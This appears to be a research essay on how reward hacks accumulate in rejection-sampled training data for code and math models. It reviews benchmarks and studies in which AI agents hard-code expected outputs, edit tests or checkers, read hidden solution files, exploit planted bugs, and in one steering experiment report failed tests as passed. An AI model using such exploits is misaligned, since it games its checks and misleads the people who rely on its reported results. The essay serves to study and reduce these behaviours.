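Another attempt is worth making as long as the ratio is higher than the penalty for a false positive. That means three attempts at a penalty of 0.7, two at 1, one at 2, and none above 5.1. The ratio levels off at about 0.6, the value for a task that is certainly hard. If the penalty is lower than that, another attempt is always worth making, so the finding that the best K is small depends on the penalty being fairly high.

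The same reasoning gives a stopping rule for the 1,000-problem example. If one hack in the training data does as much harm as four honest solutions do good, the collector should give up on a problem once the chance that the next pass is a hack exceeds one fifth, which happens after about 76 failures. The limit is about 99 failures if a hack does only twice as much harm as an honest solution does good, and about 57 if it does eight times as much. The limits are close together because the medium problems run out quickly, so a collector can choose a reasonable n without a precise estimate of the harm.

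Some evidence suggests that drawing many samples per problem doesn't improve training much, even without considering reward hacks. Rao and colleagues trained models on pairs of passing and failing answers to mathematics problems. Going from 2 to 16 samples per problem tripled the number of pairs for Llama 3.1 8B, but its average test score fell from 21.7 to 20.7. For Qwen3-4B, the score rose from 56.7 to 57.8. When they kept the number of pairs fixed for Llama, its score barely changed with the number of samples (21.3 to 21.4). These results don't isolate the effect of false positives, because drawing more samples also changes the mix of problems.

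### A stronger model or more samples

A collector who gets too few solutions from a cheap model might draw more samples or switch to a better model. Stroebl and colleagues show that drawing more samples can raise accuracy only up to a limit. If a strong model's first attempt is more likely to be correct than a weak model's test-passing program, the weak model can't match the strong one with any number of samples. This was true of several models they compared with GPT-4o.

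When the prompt asked for a naming style, a maximum line length or comments, the false positives also followed these instructions less often than the correct programs did.

Stroebl and colleagues hypothesize that the same ceiling would limit training data made by weak models, but they did not train any models to test this. A stronger model helps with hacks if it raises s more than it raises h. In the example, suppose a better model solves the hard problems 1% of the time and h stays at 0.1%. The hack share on those problems falls from 50% to 9.1%, and the share under the one-pass rule at 10,000 samples falls from 5.7% to 1.6%. A better model might also be better at cheating, which would make the gain smaller.

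### How long the tail is

The example has only three levels of difficulty, and the lowest success rate is one in a thousand. Real problem sets also include problems with lower success rates. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Llama 3 8B found at least one correct answer to 82.9% of 128 competition-style mathematics problems with 100 samples per problem, and to 98.4% with 10,000. About 20 of the problems were therefore typically solved with 10,000 samples but not with 100.

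The tail was even longer for a weaker model on harder problems. Gemma 2B solved, on average, 0.02% of 140 competitive programming problems with one sample per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. This means that after 10,000 samples each, about 10 problems had a passing sample and about 130 had none.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what shape the tail must have. On any one problem, the chance of still having no solution falls exponentially with the number of samples. But across a whole benchmark, success often improves much more slowly, following a power law. They prove that this happens if, and under mild conditions only if, the number of problems with solve rate s is proportional to s^(b − 1) near zero, where b is the exponent of the power law. The smaller b is, the more problems are very hard. Data from *Large Language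 Monkeys* fit this shape well, at least for the Pythia models Schaeffer and colleagues examined.

Meir and colleagues, citing earlier measurements on several models and datasets, report that b is usually below 1. When b is below 1, a few problems take so many attempts that the average number needed to solve a problem honestly is infinite.

As an example of such a tail, with b = 0.5, suppose each problem's solve rate s is the square of its position in a line running from 0 (hardest) to 1 (easiest). The problem a tenth of the way along then has a solve rate of 1%, the middle one has 25%, and the easiest has 100%. With h at 0.1%, keeping every pass gives a hack share of 0.3%, while keeping one pass per problem gives 1.8% at 100 samples and 4.9% at 10,000. These figures are close to those for the three groups, so the rise doesn't depend on dividing the problems into distinct groups.

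The long tail does make two things worse. One is the quality of the last samples to arrive. After n failures on a problem from such a tail, its expected solve rate is about b/n, so the chance that the next pass is a hack is roughly

nh / (nh + b)

With b = 0.5 and h = 0.1%, the share of hacks among new passes is 17% after 100 failures, 50% after 500 and 95% after 10,000. In general, it exceeds 50% once n is greater than b/h. In the three-group example, it never went above 50% because no problem had an honest solve rate below one in a thousand. Rao and colleagues conclude that at very large budgets almost all newly added samples are false, which is correct for a tail of this kind.

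Reducing the hack rate h also helps less than one would expect if the collector draws until every problem has one accepted sample. Suppose better tests cut h by a factor of 100, from 0.1% to 0.001%. The hack share under this rule falls only from 4.9% to 0.5%, because there are always some problems on which honest solutions are even rarer than the remaining hacks. For any b below 1, the share shrinks in proportion to h^b. If the collector instead keeps every pass, the share falls by the same factor as h.

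### Estimating the share for a real problem set

A collector can do this calculation for a real set by drawing a pilot batch of perhaps 100 samples per problem and using the fraction that pass to estimate each problem's pass rate, p. The hack rate, h, has to come from an audit or a guess. If the collector draws n samples per problem, the one-pass rule keeps a sample from a given problem with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, and that sample is a hack with probability h/p. The share of hacks is the expected number of hacks kept across all problems divided by the expected number of samples kept.

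Solve rates are hard to estimate for problems with no passes in the pilot. With 100 samples, a problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries usually looks the same as one that it solves once in a million. Schaeffer and colleagues deal with this by fitting a smooth distribution to all the solve rates, chosen so that the part below 1/100 (or whatever the pilot can resolve) contains the right number of problems. On artificial data with a known exponent b, this method estimated b with about a tenth of the usual method's error. Its weakness here is that it fits pass rates, which include hacks. A problem that the model can't solve, with h at 0.1%, therefore looks like one that it can solve once in a thousand tries.

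Wrong reference answers cause the same confusion. *Large Language Monkeys* examined the reasoning in 105 answers marked correct on school mathematics problems. The reasoning was sound in all 30 answers checked from problems that the model got right more than 75% of the time, but in only 11 of 15 from the five problems that it got right at most 10% of the time. Of the other four, one had faulty reasoning and three were for a problem whose reference answer was wrong. On that problem, the model occasionally made a mistake that led to the same wrong number.

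Unreliable tests add more false passes. The same team found that 34 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, had tests that could pass and fail the same program on different runs. If a wrong program passes such a test one time in fifty, a false pass is unlikely with one sample but likely with 250 samples per issue. For those issues, the team ran the tests 11 times on each program and took the majority result. A collector can avoid most of these reruns by repeating the tests only on samples that have already passed, starting with the problems that have the fewest passes.

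## Whether exploits become more frequent as problems get harder

So far we have held the hack rate, h, at 0.1% on every problem, however low the honest solve rate, s. In real models, h may change as s falls. A model that keeps failing might start to cheat more often, or a problem too hard to solve might also be too hard to cheat on. The hack share depends on the ratio of h to s, so it matters how fast h changes compared with s.

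### Three possibilities

The simplest possibility is that h stays the same, since hard-coding a few answers is as easy on a hard problem as on an easy one.

The second is that h rises as s falls, because the model turns to exploits after failing. In agent runs, this can happen even if the model is no more inclined to cheat on any single try. Suppose an agent can make up to 20 attempts per run and stops when the tests pass, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of passing by an exploit. If half of its honest attempts succeed, most runs end quickly, and about 0.2% end in a hack. If only 0.1% succeed, most runs use all 20 attempts, and about 2% end in a hack. The hack rate per run is ten times higher, but the hack share among passing runs is 50%, the same as among single passing attempts, because retrying until something passes doesn't change the share. It rises further only if repeated failure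 makes the model more willing to cheat.

The third possibility is that h falls along with s, because exploits need skill too. A model has to know the expected output to hard-code an answer, and it has to find the checker and understand how it works to tamper with it. A model that can't find its way around a large codebase may be unable to do either.

The table below shows how each possibility affects the set of 1,000 problems from the previous section, where s is 50% on the easy problems, 5% on the medium ones and 0.1% on the hard ones. The last column is for a collector who draws 10,000 samples per problem and keeps one that passes.

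| Hack rate | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hack share on hard problems | Hack share overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | 5.7% |
| Rises tenfold | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 91% | 10.9% |
| Falls tenfold | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Falls as fast as s | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0002% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Even if h falls tenfold, the hack share on the hard problems is about 45 times the share on the easy ones. The share would stay level only if h fell as fast as s, which here means by a factor of 500. So evidence that models cheat somewhat less on hard problems would not show that the accepted samples from those problems are safe.

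False positives in general may follow a pattern close to the last row. Their share among passing patches is nearly flat in SWE-Gym, a set of real software issues for training agents, though many of these false positives are probably honest mistakes. The experiments below are about exploits.

### Harder versions of the same task

The most direct test is to make a task harder and leave the opportunities to cheat alone. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tried this with 13 models, which used tools to clean data, search logs, speed up programs and reconstruct damaged datasets. Each step had a standard and a hard version. The hard versions had two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, stricter output formats and more hidden checks. All 13 models cheated more often on the hard versions. These are six of them:

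| Model | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 1.6 |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 6.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | – |

The rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be statistically significant on its own, and Thaman bases the claim on the pattern across all the models.

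Longer runs might explain part of this. A successful honest run took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones, so an agent that cheated at a constant rate per tool call would cheat about twice as often on the hard versions. The seven models with the highest initial rates roughly fit this pattern, with increases by factors of 1.6 to 2.1. The rates of the four models with low but non-zero initial rates rose by factors of 4.5 to 6.5, which is more than run length can easily explain.

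The hard versions may have offered somewhat more opportunities to cheat, although Thaman writes that they offered the same ones. They contained more decoys, which the benchmark's rules for a more secure set-up list among the files that an agent might misuse. Some of the increase in exploits could come from having more such files to open.

These rates can't be converted into hack shares. Thaman scores cheating and correctness separately, and a run can count as both. In one log-searching task, o3 found a file of precomputed answers that the task description never mentioned and copied them into its output. The run was graded correct and also logged as an exploit. Other runs logged as exploits failed. Calculating a share requires the number of exploits that passed the tests and the number of honest solutions on the hard versions, and the paper gives neither.

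Thaman also linked the steps into chains of up to seven, where each step needs the output of the one before. Cheating rose with chain length, but most of the rise came at length five. The fifth step is the first the grader checks against hidden data, so the agent can't verify its own work. Uncertainty about whether the work is right may therefore explain the rise as much as the amount of work does.

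*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) varied difficulty more finely, using three games with five levels each. The researchers cut the number of guesses in the word game Wordle from six to two, raised the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle from three to seven, and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle with 5 to 50 random moves. The agents could also access a small file system where the researchers had hidden the solution and a copy of the game's source code with a bug in it. A program recorded every time an agent read the solution or used the bug, so the count didn't depend on anyone's judgement.

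For most of the five models and most games, hacking rose with each increase in difficulty. In a Wordle game that allowed two guesses, one model read in the source code that the game completes short guesses with letters from the secret word. It planned to exploit this by guessing a single letter, but then found the solution file and used that instead.

The evidence is weaker than the design suggests, because each combination of model, game and level had only 10 runs, so a single run changes a rate by ten percentage points. The hack share can't be calculated from these results either, because the win rates are not split by difficulty. Roth and colleagues do publish win rates for a larger set of games, but these can't be combined with the hack rates for that set, because the hack rate is the fraction of three-game series with at least one hack, while the win rate covers only single games without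 a hack.

### Problems with broken tests

In the extreme case, no honest solution can pass. ImpossibleBench, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), takes problems from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, and changes the tests so that they contradict the task or each other. Because s is zero, every pass is an exploit, and the hack share is 100% if anything passes. The benchmark therefore can't show how the share changes, but it measures h in this case.

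This h varies widely. Gabor and colleagues cite rates of around 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4 on the LiveCodeBench version. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found that on the SWE-bench version, Qwen3.6-27B cheated in 97% of runs on one impossible task and 41% on another. If h depended only on s, these rates would be much closer together, at least for the same model.

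The one clean conversion to hack shares comes from *EvilGenie*, which contains both sound problems and flawed ones. Gabor and colleagues ran three agents (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI) once on each of 145 sound problems and 9 flawed ones. Their percentages imply the following counts:

| | Sound problems | Flawed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 435 | 27 |
| Passed the visible tests | 276 | 13 |
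| Of these, correct | 264 | 5 |
| Of these, hacks | 2 | 8 |
| Honest solve rate (s) | 61% | 19% |
| Hack rate (h) | 0.5% | 30% |
| Hack share | 0.7% | 62% |

The count of two leaves out the Gemini run that edited the test script but submitted a correct program. It also leaves out six heuristic programs by Claude, which would raise the hack share on sound problems to 2.9% if counted. The published tables for the flawed problems differ by one run for two of the agents.

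Almost all of the difference in hack share comes from the hack rate, h. The honest solve rate is about a third as high on the flawed problems, but if h had stayed at 0.5%, their hack share would have been only 2.4%. h was about 65 times higher on those problems. That figure is imprecise because there were only nine of them, but an increase this large is hard to explain by chance.

Flawed problems differ from hard ones, though, so this should not be read as an effect of difficulty. On a flawed problem, an agent can write a correct program, see it fail and then hard-code the output that the tests require, whereas on a hard but sound problem it has no correct program to begin with. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models hard-code an answer more readily when it is valid but arbitrary than when it is wrong. That would explain why GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated more on the flawed problems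 in that study (44% and 33%) than on ImpossibleBench.

Two problems with the same low pass rate can have very different hack rates. If h is 30%, a flawed problem with no honest passes would produce about 30 hacks per hundred runs, and a collector would mistake it for a problem of medium difficulty.

### Stronger models and harder tasks

Difficulty also depends on the model, so another approach is to give the same problems to stronger and weaker models. Gabor and colleagues did this with ten models in a shared agent program. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less. However, the problems were easier for the stronger models, and Gabor and colleagues write that they can't rule out that hacking has merely moved to harder tasks.

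METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found reward hacking in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs (2.3%) on longer and more complex tasks than those in *EvilGenie*, where GPT-5's rate on the sound problems was 0.7%. This fits the idea that exploits become more frequent as problems get harder, but the set-ups differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The choice of model can affect how often exploits occur more than problem difficulty does. On Thaman's standard tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated 23 times as often as DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training but had much less reinforcement learning afterwards. No model in the study showed a comparable change in its cheating rate between the standard and hard versions of the tasks, so a collector who switches models should measure h again.

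### Longer programs and larger datasets

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used program length as a measure of difficulty. Agents wrote 30 pieces of software, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would, without adding any requirements. The paper measured hacking as the gap between the percentages of visible and hidden tests that a program passed.

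The gap grew with the length of the reference program. Its 90th percentile, which describes the worst runs, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in length. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

But most of this gap is not cheating in the sense used here. Zhao and colleagues read a selection of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Typically, a database could join tables and group rows but failed when a query did both. These are accidental false positives or incomplete programs, so the result mainly shows that tests of single features miss more bugs as programs grow.

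The share of hacks among test-passing samples can't be calculated from this measure, because it compares percentages of tests passed. The calculation requires knowing which programs passed every visible test and which of those were exploits.

In one exploit, Codex was supposed to write a C compiler but instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. A hack like this takes little work however hard the task is. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the table because it had the higher visible score.

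Adding tests of combined features to the visible set reduced the gap from 35 to 9 points for the database but increased it by 25 points for the C compiler. Better tests may lower h, but they can also lower s by making a task harder to pass honestly.

In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), agents had to predict values in a table, and the amount of data determined how hard this was to do honestly. Each of the three tasks contained a shortcut that raised the score on a public test set but not on a hidden one. In the first, rows from the same source appeared in both the training and test data, so an agent could look up that source's average instead of predicting each value. In the second, test rows had near-copies in the training data. In the third, the labels were set by coin flips, so no honest method could do better than 50%.

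Across seven agents, hacking fell as the data grew, from 70.7% with 100 rows to 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data makes the honest pattern easier to find. The drop supports the idea that models cheat more when honest work is harder, but some of the extra hacking on small datasets may be overfitting. With 100 rows, the public test set has only 20, so an agent that tries many ideas will score well on it partly by luck. The judges were told to count a large gap between the public and hidden scores as hacking, even if the agent had only optimized in the ordinary way. On the task with shared sources, hacking did not fall with more data.

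The coin-flip task is the best counterexample to a rising hack rate. An honest gain was impossible, yet the judges found hacking in only 16.3% of runs, compared with 82.5% and 72.5% on the other two tasks. The rate was low partly because reading the test labels did not count as hacking unless the final solution used them. The two judges also disagreed more on this task than on the others, with one finding hacking in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%. But the shortcuts also differed. Averaging by source is a standard technique that an agent might use without thinking, whereas fitting the public labels meant breaking an explicit rule.

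*BAITBENCH* gives every run a score but sets no pass mark, so it has no passing samples among which to measure the share of hacks.

### What happens before a hack

If failure drives models to cheat, a trace of that failure might be visible inside the model before it cheats. To look for one in *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues had three models write short stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering a backup, that were going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. The average difference between a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) for the two kinds of story gave them a direction they call *task badness*. As a check, they told the models that a fix had failed for the Nth time. The task-badness signal rose with N up to about ten failures and then levelled off.

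In 48 runs where Qwen3.6-27B cheated on an impossible coding task, the signal rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations over the ten turns before the first hack. In 48 runs where it didn't cheat, the signal rose by only 0.2 percentage points. After the hack, the signal in the cheating runs fell almost to the level of runs on a solvable task. The signal is a poor warning of cheating, however, because 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which the cheating runs hacked.

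Changing the task badness signal also changed how often Qwen cheated. On the task where it cheated 97% of the time, subtracting a moderate amount of the signal cut the rate to 39%. On the task with a 41% rate, adding it raised the rate to 87%. The model still identified the tests as impossible, but it gave up on honest fixes sooner when the signal was added and later when it was subtracted. These interventions were about ten times larger than the signal's natural rise, so the natural rise probably explains only some of the cheating. Subtracting even more stopped the cheating, but the model began to report failed tests as passed.

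The evidence from solvable problems is much weaker. Qwen also worked on a competition problem where a forbidden function returned the answer. The signal was higher before a hack there too, but only five runs cheated, while 19 failed honestly and 15 solved the problem on the first try. By those counts, hacks would make up 5 of the 20 passing runs on this one problem. The share would be lower if the comparison left out other runs that solved it after a rejection.

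The other two models fit the account less well. Gemma-4-31B's signal rose less on the impossible task, and on a business task it differed only at the moment of the hack. GPT-OSS-20B's signal was high in all failing runs, whether or not the model went on to cheat.

This mechanism requires the model to find out that it is failing. An agent that runs the tests repeatedly will find out, but a model that writes a single answer without seeing the result can only guess. The experiments in which hacking rose with difficulty all used agents that could see the results of their actions, so they are better evidence about agent runs than about single programs sampled from a prompt. For those programs, a constant h may be more accurate.

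### How far the results carry over

One objection is that researchers often plant the exploits, which makes them easier to find than natural ones. Roth and colleagues measured the effect by hiding the Wordle solution at six levels of difficulty, from a location stated in the instructions to an encrypted file deep among decoy folders. Hacking fell steadily as the file became harder to find. Two models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, cheated every time when told where the file was and never otherwise. Rates from planted exploits are therefore a poor estimate of h in ordinary data.

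They may still be informative about the trend, because an easy exploit should raise h on both easy and hard tasks. But both Thaman and Roth et al. tried to keep the exploit equally easy as the task got harder. This isolates the tendency to cheat, but it excludes the possibility that exploits also become harder. In real software tasks, a harder problem may come with a larger codebase and a more complicated checker.

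Attempts to cheat sometimes fail. The percentages for Claude on the sound problems in *EvilGenie* imply that two of its three hard-coded programs failed even the visible tests. In the games, reading the solution reliably helped agents win, but using a bug often didn't. An experiment that counts attempts could therefore show more cheating on hard tasks even if h stays level.

The other objection is that the tests are broken, and a model that faces an impossible test may take the task as a request to make the tests pass by whatever means. In one of the Qwen runs, the model decided that the test had a typo that should be corrected. Gabor and colleagues point out that many of the hacks in ImpossibleBench are corrections of this sort, which a user might even want. But the instructions explicitly said not to modify the tests, and some models quoted that instruction while considering what to do.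 The motive doesn't change the accepted set, but the objection does weaken the case for using these rates to predict behaviour on hard problems with sound tests.

The best available guide for those problems is the increase of roughly 2 to 6 times that Thaman found between standard and hard versions. If h on the hard problems in the 1,000-problem example rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the hack share on them rises from 50% to 67%. If h rises to 0.6%, the share is 86%. Under the one-pass rule with 10,000 samples per problem, the share in the whole set would rise from 5.7% to 7.4% or 9.3%, respectively. The largest drop in these experiments was on the coin-flip task, where agents cheated about a fifth as often as on the other two. If h fell from 0.1% by the same factor, the hack share on the hard problems would still be about 17%.

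## Choosing hard problems on purpose

Hacks make up the largest share of accepted samples on hard problems, even if models cheat somewhat less there. Many collectors concentrate on these problems because a model learns little from more examples of problems it already solves. They select problems with a low pass rate, set larger quotas for hard problems, or have a model write new problems until enough of them are hard. These methods shift the accepted set towards problems where honest solutions are rare. They also favour problems with broken tests, since tests that reject correct solutions make a problem look hard.

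### Larger quotas for hard problems

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued for quotas in *DART-Math*, using mathematics problems. They examined part of MetaMathQA, a popular training set made by rejection sampling. The set had no new solutions for 51.1% of the hardest problems, and the hardest level supplied only 10.5% of the samples. This happens because collectors usually draw the same number of samples for every problem, and few samples for hard problems pass.

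Their remedy was to keep sampling each problem until it had enough correct answers. In one version, the quota is 40 correct answers for every problem. In the other, it is proportional to the problem's *fail rate*, the fraction of wrong answers in a trial batch, and the hardest problems get 192. A limit on the number of samples stops the search on problems that never fill their quota.

The quotas helped. Llama 3 8B scored 46.6% on the MATH benchmark after training on the set weighted towards hard problems, compared with 39.7% after training on an ordinary set of the same size. Two stronger models gained only about one point on average over six benchmarks. Ensuring that each hard problem had at least one solution did little for the MATH score, so anyone following this recipe will want many solutions per hard problem. That takes a lot of sampling. Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million samples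 to build two sets of about 590,000 each.

They suggest that the same method could improve code generation. To see what it would do to the hack share, take the set of 1,000 problems from earlier, with 600 easy, 300 medium and 100 hard problems and a hack rate, h, of 0.1% on all of them. Keeping every pass gives a hack share of 0.3%. The quotas give these shares:

| Accepted samples per problem | No limit on draws | At most 8,192 draws per problem |
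|---|---|---|
| 40 for every problem | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| 96 easy, 183 medium, 192 hard | 8.2% | 1.8% |

Without a limit, a hard problem takes about 96,000 draws to fill its quota of 192, and half of its accepted samples are hacks. With the limit, sampling stops at about 16 accepted samples per hard problem under either quota. The larger quotas then mostly add samples from easy and medium problems, so they give the lower share of hacks in the last column.

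A collector who raises the limit to fill more quotas therefore also gets more hacks. Collectors have some reason to raise it, since Tong and colleagues found that the limit had to be at least 8,000 draws before 90% of problems filled their difficulty-weighted quotas. They also warn that if the limit is too high, sampling may go on indefinitely for "particularly difficult or noisy queries". For code, noisy queries would include problems with broken tests, where extra draws can yield only exploits.

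### Selecting by pass rate

A collector can also draw a trial batch of samples and drop the problems that the model solves too often. Collectors usually drop problems with no passing samples as well, since these contribute no solutions.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, deliberately chose hard problems to compare search methods. They took questions from LiveCodeBench on which Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of passing even once in 64 tries, which means a pass rate below about one in 2,100. They then kept the nine questions that at least one of three search methods had passed. An unsolvable question could meet both conditions if the model passed it by an exploit once in 5,000 tries.

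The pass rate comes from the same tests used to decide which samples to keep. One pass in 1,000 tries may be an honest solution to a hard problem or a hack on an unsolvable one, so a collector who uses low pass rates to find hard problems will pick both kinds.

Dropping problems that have no passing samples is meant to remove the unsolvable ones, and it works well when there are few samples. If h is 0.1%, an unsolvable problem has a 0.8% chance of getting through this filter after 8 samples and a 63% chance after 1,000. Hard problems call for large sampling budgets, which make the filter much weaker.

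### Flawed tests among unsolved problems

How much this matters depends on how many apparently hard problems are really flawed. Zhang and colleagues measured this in a November 2026 audit of SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 tasks taken from real software projects. In each task, an agent reads a report of a bug or missing feature, called an issue, and changes the code. The change is then graded by hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. SWE-Gym's creators had checked that the developers' fix passes these tests and that the original code fails them, but not that other correct fixes would pass.

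In the audit, two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each read every check that a fix must newly pass and judged whether it could reject a correct fix. For each suspicious check, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the developers' version in the disputed detail, then ran the tests on it. A task counted against SWE-Gym only if the tests rejected such a fix and a model judged the fix reasonable. The models that rated the checks were not shown how often the task had been solved.

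Of the 2,001 tasks judged this way, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects correct fixes. In about half of these, the tests checked behaviour that the issue never asked for.

Zhang and colleagues also had a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempt each task eight times. They then drew a sample of 512 tasks for training, leaving out tasks that the model always solved. In that sample, flawed tests were far more common among tasks without a single pass:

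| Tasks with tests that reject correct fixes | Never solved (77 tasks) | Sometimes solved (435 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding tasks that could be repaired | 74% | 20% |
| Including repaired tasks | 83% | 28% |
| Excluding repaired tasks and disputed verdicts | 68% | 13% |

The middle row is closest to the definition of a flawed problem used so far. The pattern also holds among tasks with only one such test, where the figures were 62% and 12%, so harder tasks having more tests doesn't fully explain it.

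The verdicts still rely on language models to decide which alternative fixes are reasonable. To check the verdicts, two of the researchers labelled a random sample by hand, without AI help and without seeing what the audit had decided. For 45 checks that the audit had flagged, they judged whether the issue or the existing code settled the disputed detail. Both said it was left open in 33 cases, including all 8 from never-solved tasks but only 25 of the 37 from sometimes-solved ones. Of 30 unflagged checks, one researcher considered three faulty and the other considered one faulty.

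So the audit probably flags too many of the sometimes-solved tasks, which would make the real contrast larger. But the sample has only eight never-solved tasks, and the paper's own authors labelled them. Human annotators in a separate project, PAIChecker, found a contrast in the same direction across a larger pool. Tests or fixes went beyond the issue in 61% of never-solved tasks and 21% of sometimes-solved ones.

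Repairing the tasks provided another check. The task moto-4846 comes from a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. According to the issue, removing a permission that doesn't exist should raise an error, as it does on the real service. The hidden test also requires an exact error message, which isn't in the issue. Qwen3.5-9B failed all eight attempts. After Zhang and colleagues added a sentence to the issue stating the message, the model passed seven out of eight, so the task had only looked hard because the message was missing. Across 154 repaired tasks, the average number of passes rose by 2.1 out of eight, while 92 tasks left as they were showed no change when measured again.

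### What this mix does to the accepted set

Agents on SWE-Gym can't see the tests, so the 74% figure doesn't measure cheating. But a collector could have the same mix of problems in a setting where cheating is possible.

Take 100 problems that the model almost never passes. Of these, 26 are sound, with s and h both at 0.1%. The other 74 are unsolvable, so every pass on them is an exploit, and h is 0.1% here too. The collector draws 1,000 samples per problem and keeps one pass from each problem that has any:

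| | Problems | Chance of any pass | Accepted samples | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 26 | 86% | 22.5 | 11.2 |
| Unsolvable | 74 | 63% | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| All | 100 | | 69.3 | 58.0 |

The hack share is about 84%. The collector sees 69 problems that look difficult, each with a solution that passed, and only 11 of those solutions are honest. If a problem has exactly one pass, the chance that the pass is a hack rises to 90%.

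With eight samples per problem, the same 100 problems would yield about one accepted sample. The share of hacks would be nearly as high, at 79%, but there would be far fewer of them than with the large budget, too few to matter much in a large dataset.

The illustration is pessimistic in assuming that every flawed test makes s zero, because some correct solutions may happen to satisfy a flawed test. If s were 0.01% on the 74 flawed problems, the share would be 78%. In the SWE-Gym sample, 85 of the 142 flawed tasks had at least one pass in eight attempts.

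One of these, from the data analysis library pandas, is to add a warning that appears when someone uses an outdated feature. The issue doesn't give the wording, but the test requires the developers' exact sentence. The model produced it in two of its first eight attempts, perhaps because it remembered the sentence from pandas itself. During training, 8 of 48 samples passed, and another 11 would have passed if the test had not checked the wording. The passes are honest, so a flawed problem can supply good samples.

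Rare passes are some evidence that a problem is sound. Zhang and colleagues gave never-solved tasks 16 further attempts with a larger budget. Of the tasks that remained unsolved, 79% were flawed, compared with 34% of those that now had a pass. But where a model can cheat, it can pass a flawed problem with a reward hack, which makes the problem look more likely to be sound.

A collector can check the tests before selecting problems. The SWE-Gym audit cost at least $1.30 per task in model use. Just reading the tests is cheaper and usually gave the same verdict. Claude's first reading, before anyone ran an alternative fix, agreed with the final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT's on 95%. If a check like this removed nine out of ten unsolvable problems from the illustration, the hack share would fall from 84% to 59%. Removing all of them would lower it to 50%, and that remaining share is due to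 the difficulty of the sound problems.

### Puzzles written to be hard

A collector who runs out of hard problems can have a language model write more. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called ACES. Each puzzle is a short checking program. An answer is a second program, which counts as correct if its output makes the checker return True.

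In ACES, Llama 3 70B attempts each new puzzle 50 times. ACES discards puzzles with no pass and scores the rest by their failure rate, so a puzzle with exactly one pass gets the highest possible score, 98 out of 100. High-scoring puzzles are more likely to serve as examples when the model writes new ones. If the one pass were a hack on an unsolvable puzzle, that puzzle would still get the highest score and be more likely to serve as an example.

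Pourcel and colleagues recognized that a puzzle could get a high score unfairly. If its checker returned True at random, once in 50 runs, the puzzle could look very hard. They had not seen this happen, but they had seen a similar problem with the labels that describe which skills a puzzle needs. The model sometimes wrote an easy puzzle and listed rare skills that the puzzle didn't require. ACES then chose these puzzles as examples too often, and the misleading descriptions spread. Having a model describe each finished puzzle separately, without telling it which skills the puzzle was supposed to need, reduced the problem.

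The ACES team later used the method with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. A team member described the work in a blog post, not a reviewed paper. The team generated a large pool of puzzles, removed near-duplicates and kept the hardest as a benchmark. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b did surprisingly well on it, so the team looked at its answers. More than 10% of its apparent solutions were exploits. Some returned an object that the checker wrongly accepted, while others altered the checker or the software it relied on. The team had seen no exploits of this kind in the 2024 experiments.

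They then tested about 80 open-weight models on 250 puzzles, with 10 samples per puzzle. Nearly all the exploits came from 10 to 15 of the models. The clearest pattern was that models cheated more with reasoning than without it. In every comparison between versions of the same model, the reasoning version produced more exploits, from 2 to 22.8 times as many, with a median of about 3.5. The largest difference was for Microsoft's Phi-4, which produced 5 exploits in 2,500 samples without reasoning and 114 with it.

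None of the weak models cheated much, which supports the idea that exploits take some skill. But skill alone doesn't lead to cheating, since Qwen3-Coder-480B and Mistral Large solved a fair number of puzzles with almost no exploits. Switching to a reasoning model to get more solutions to hard problems may therefore raise h along with s.

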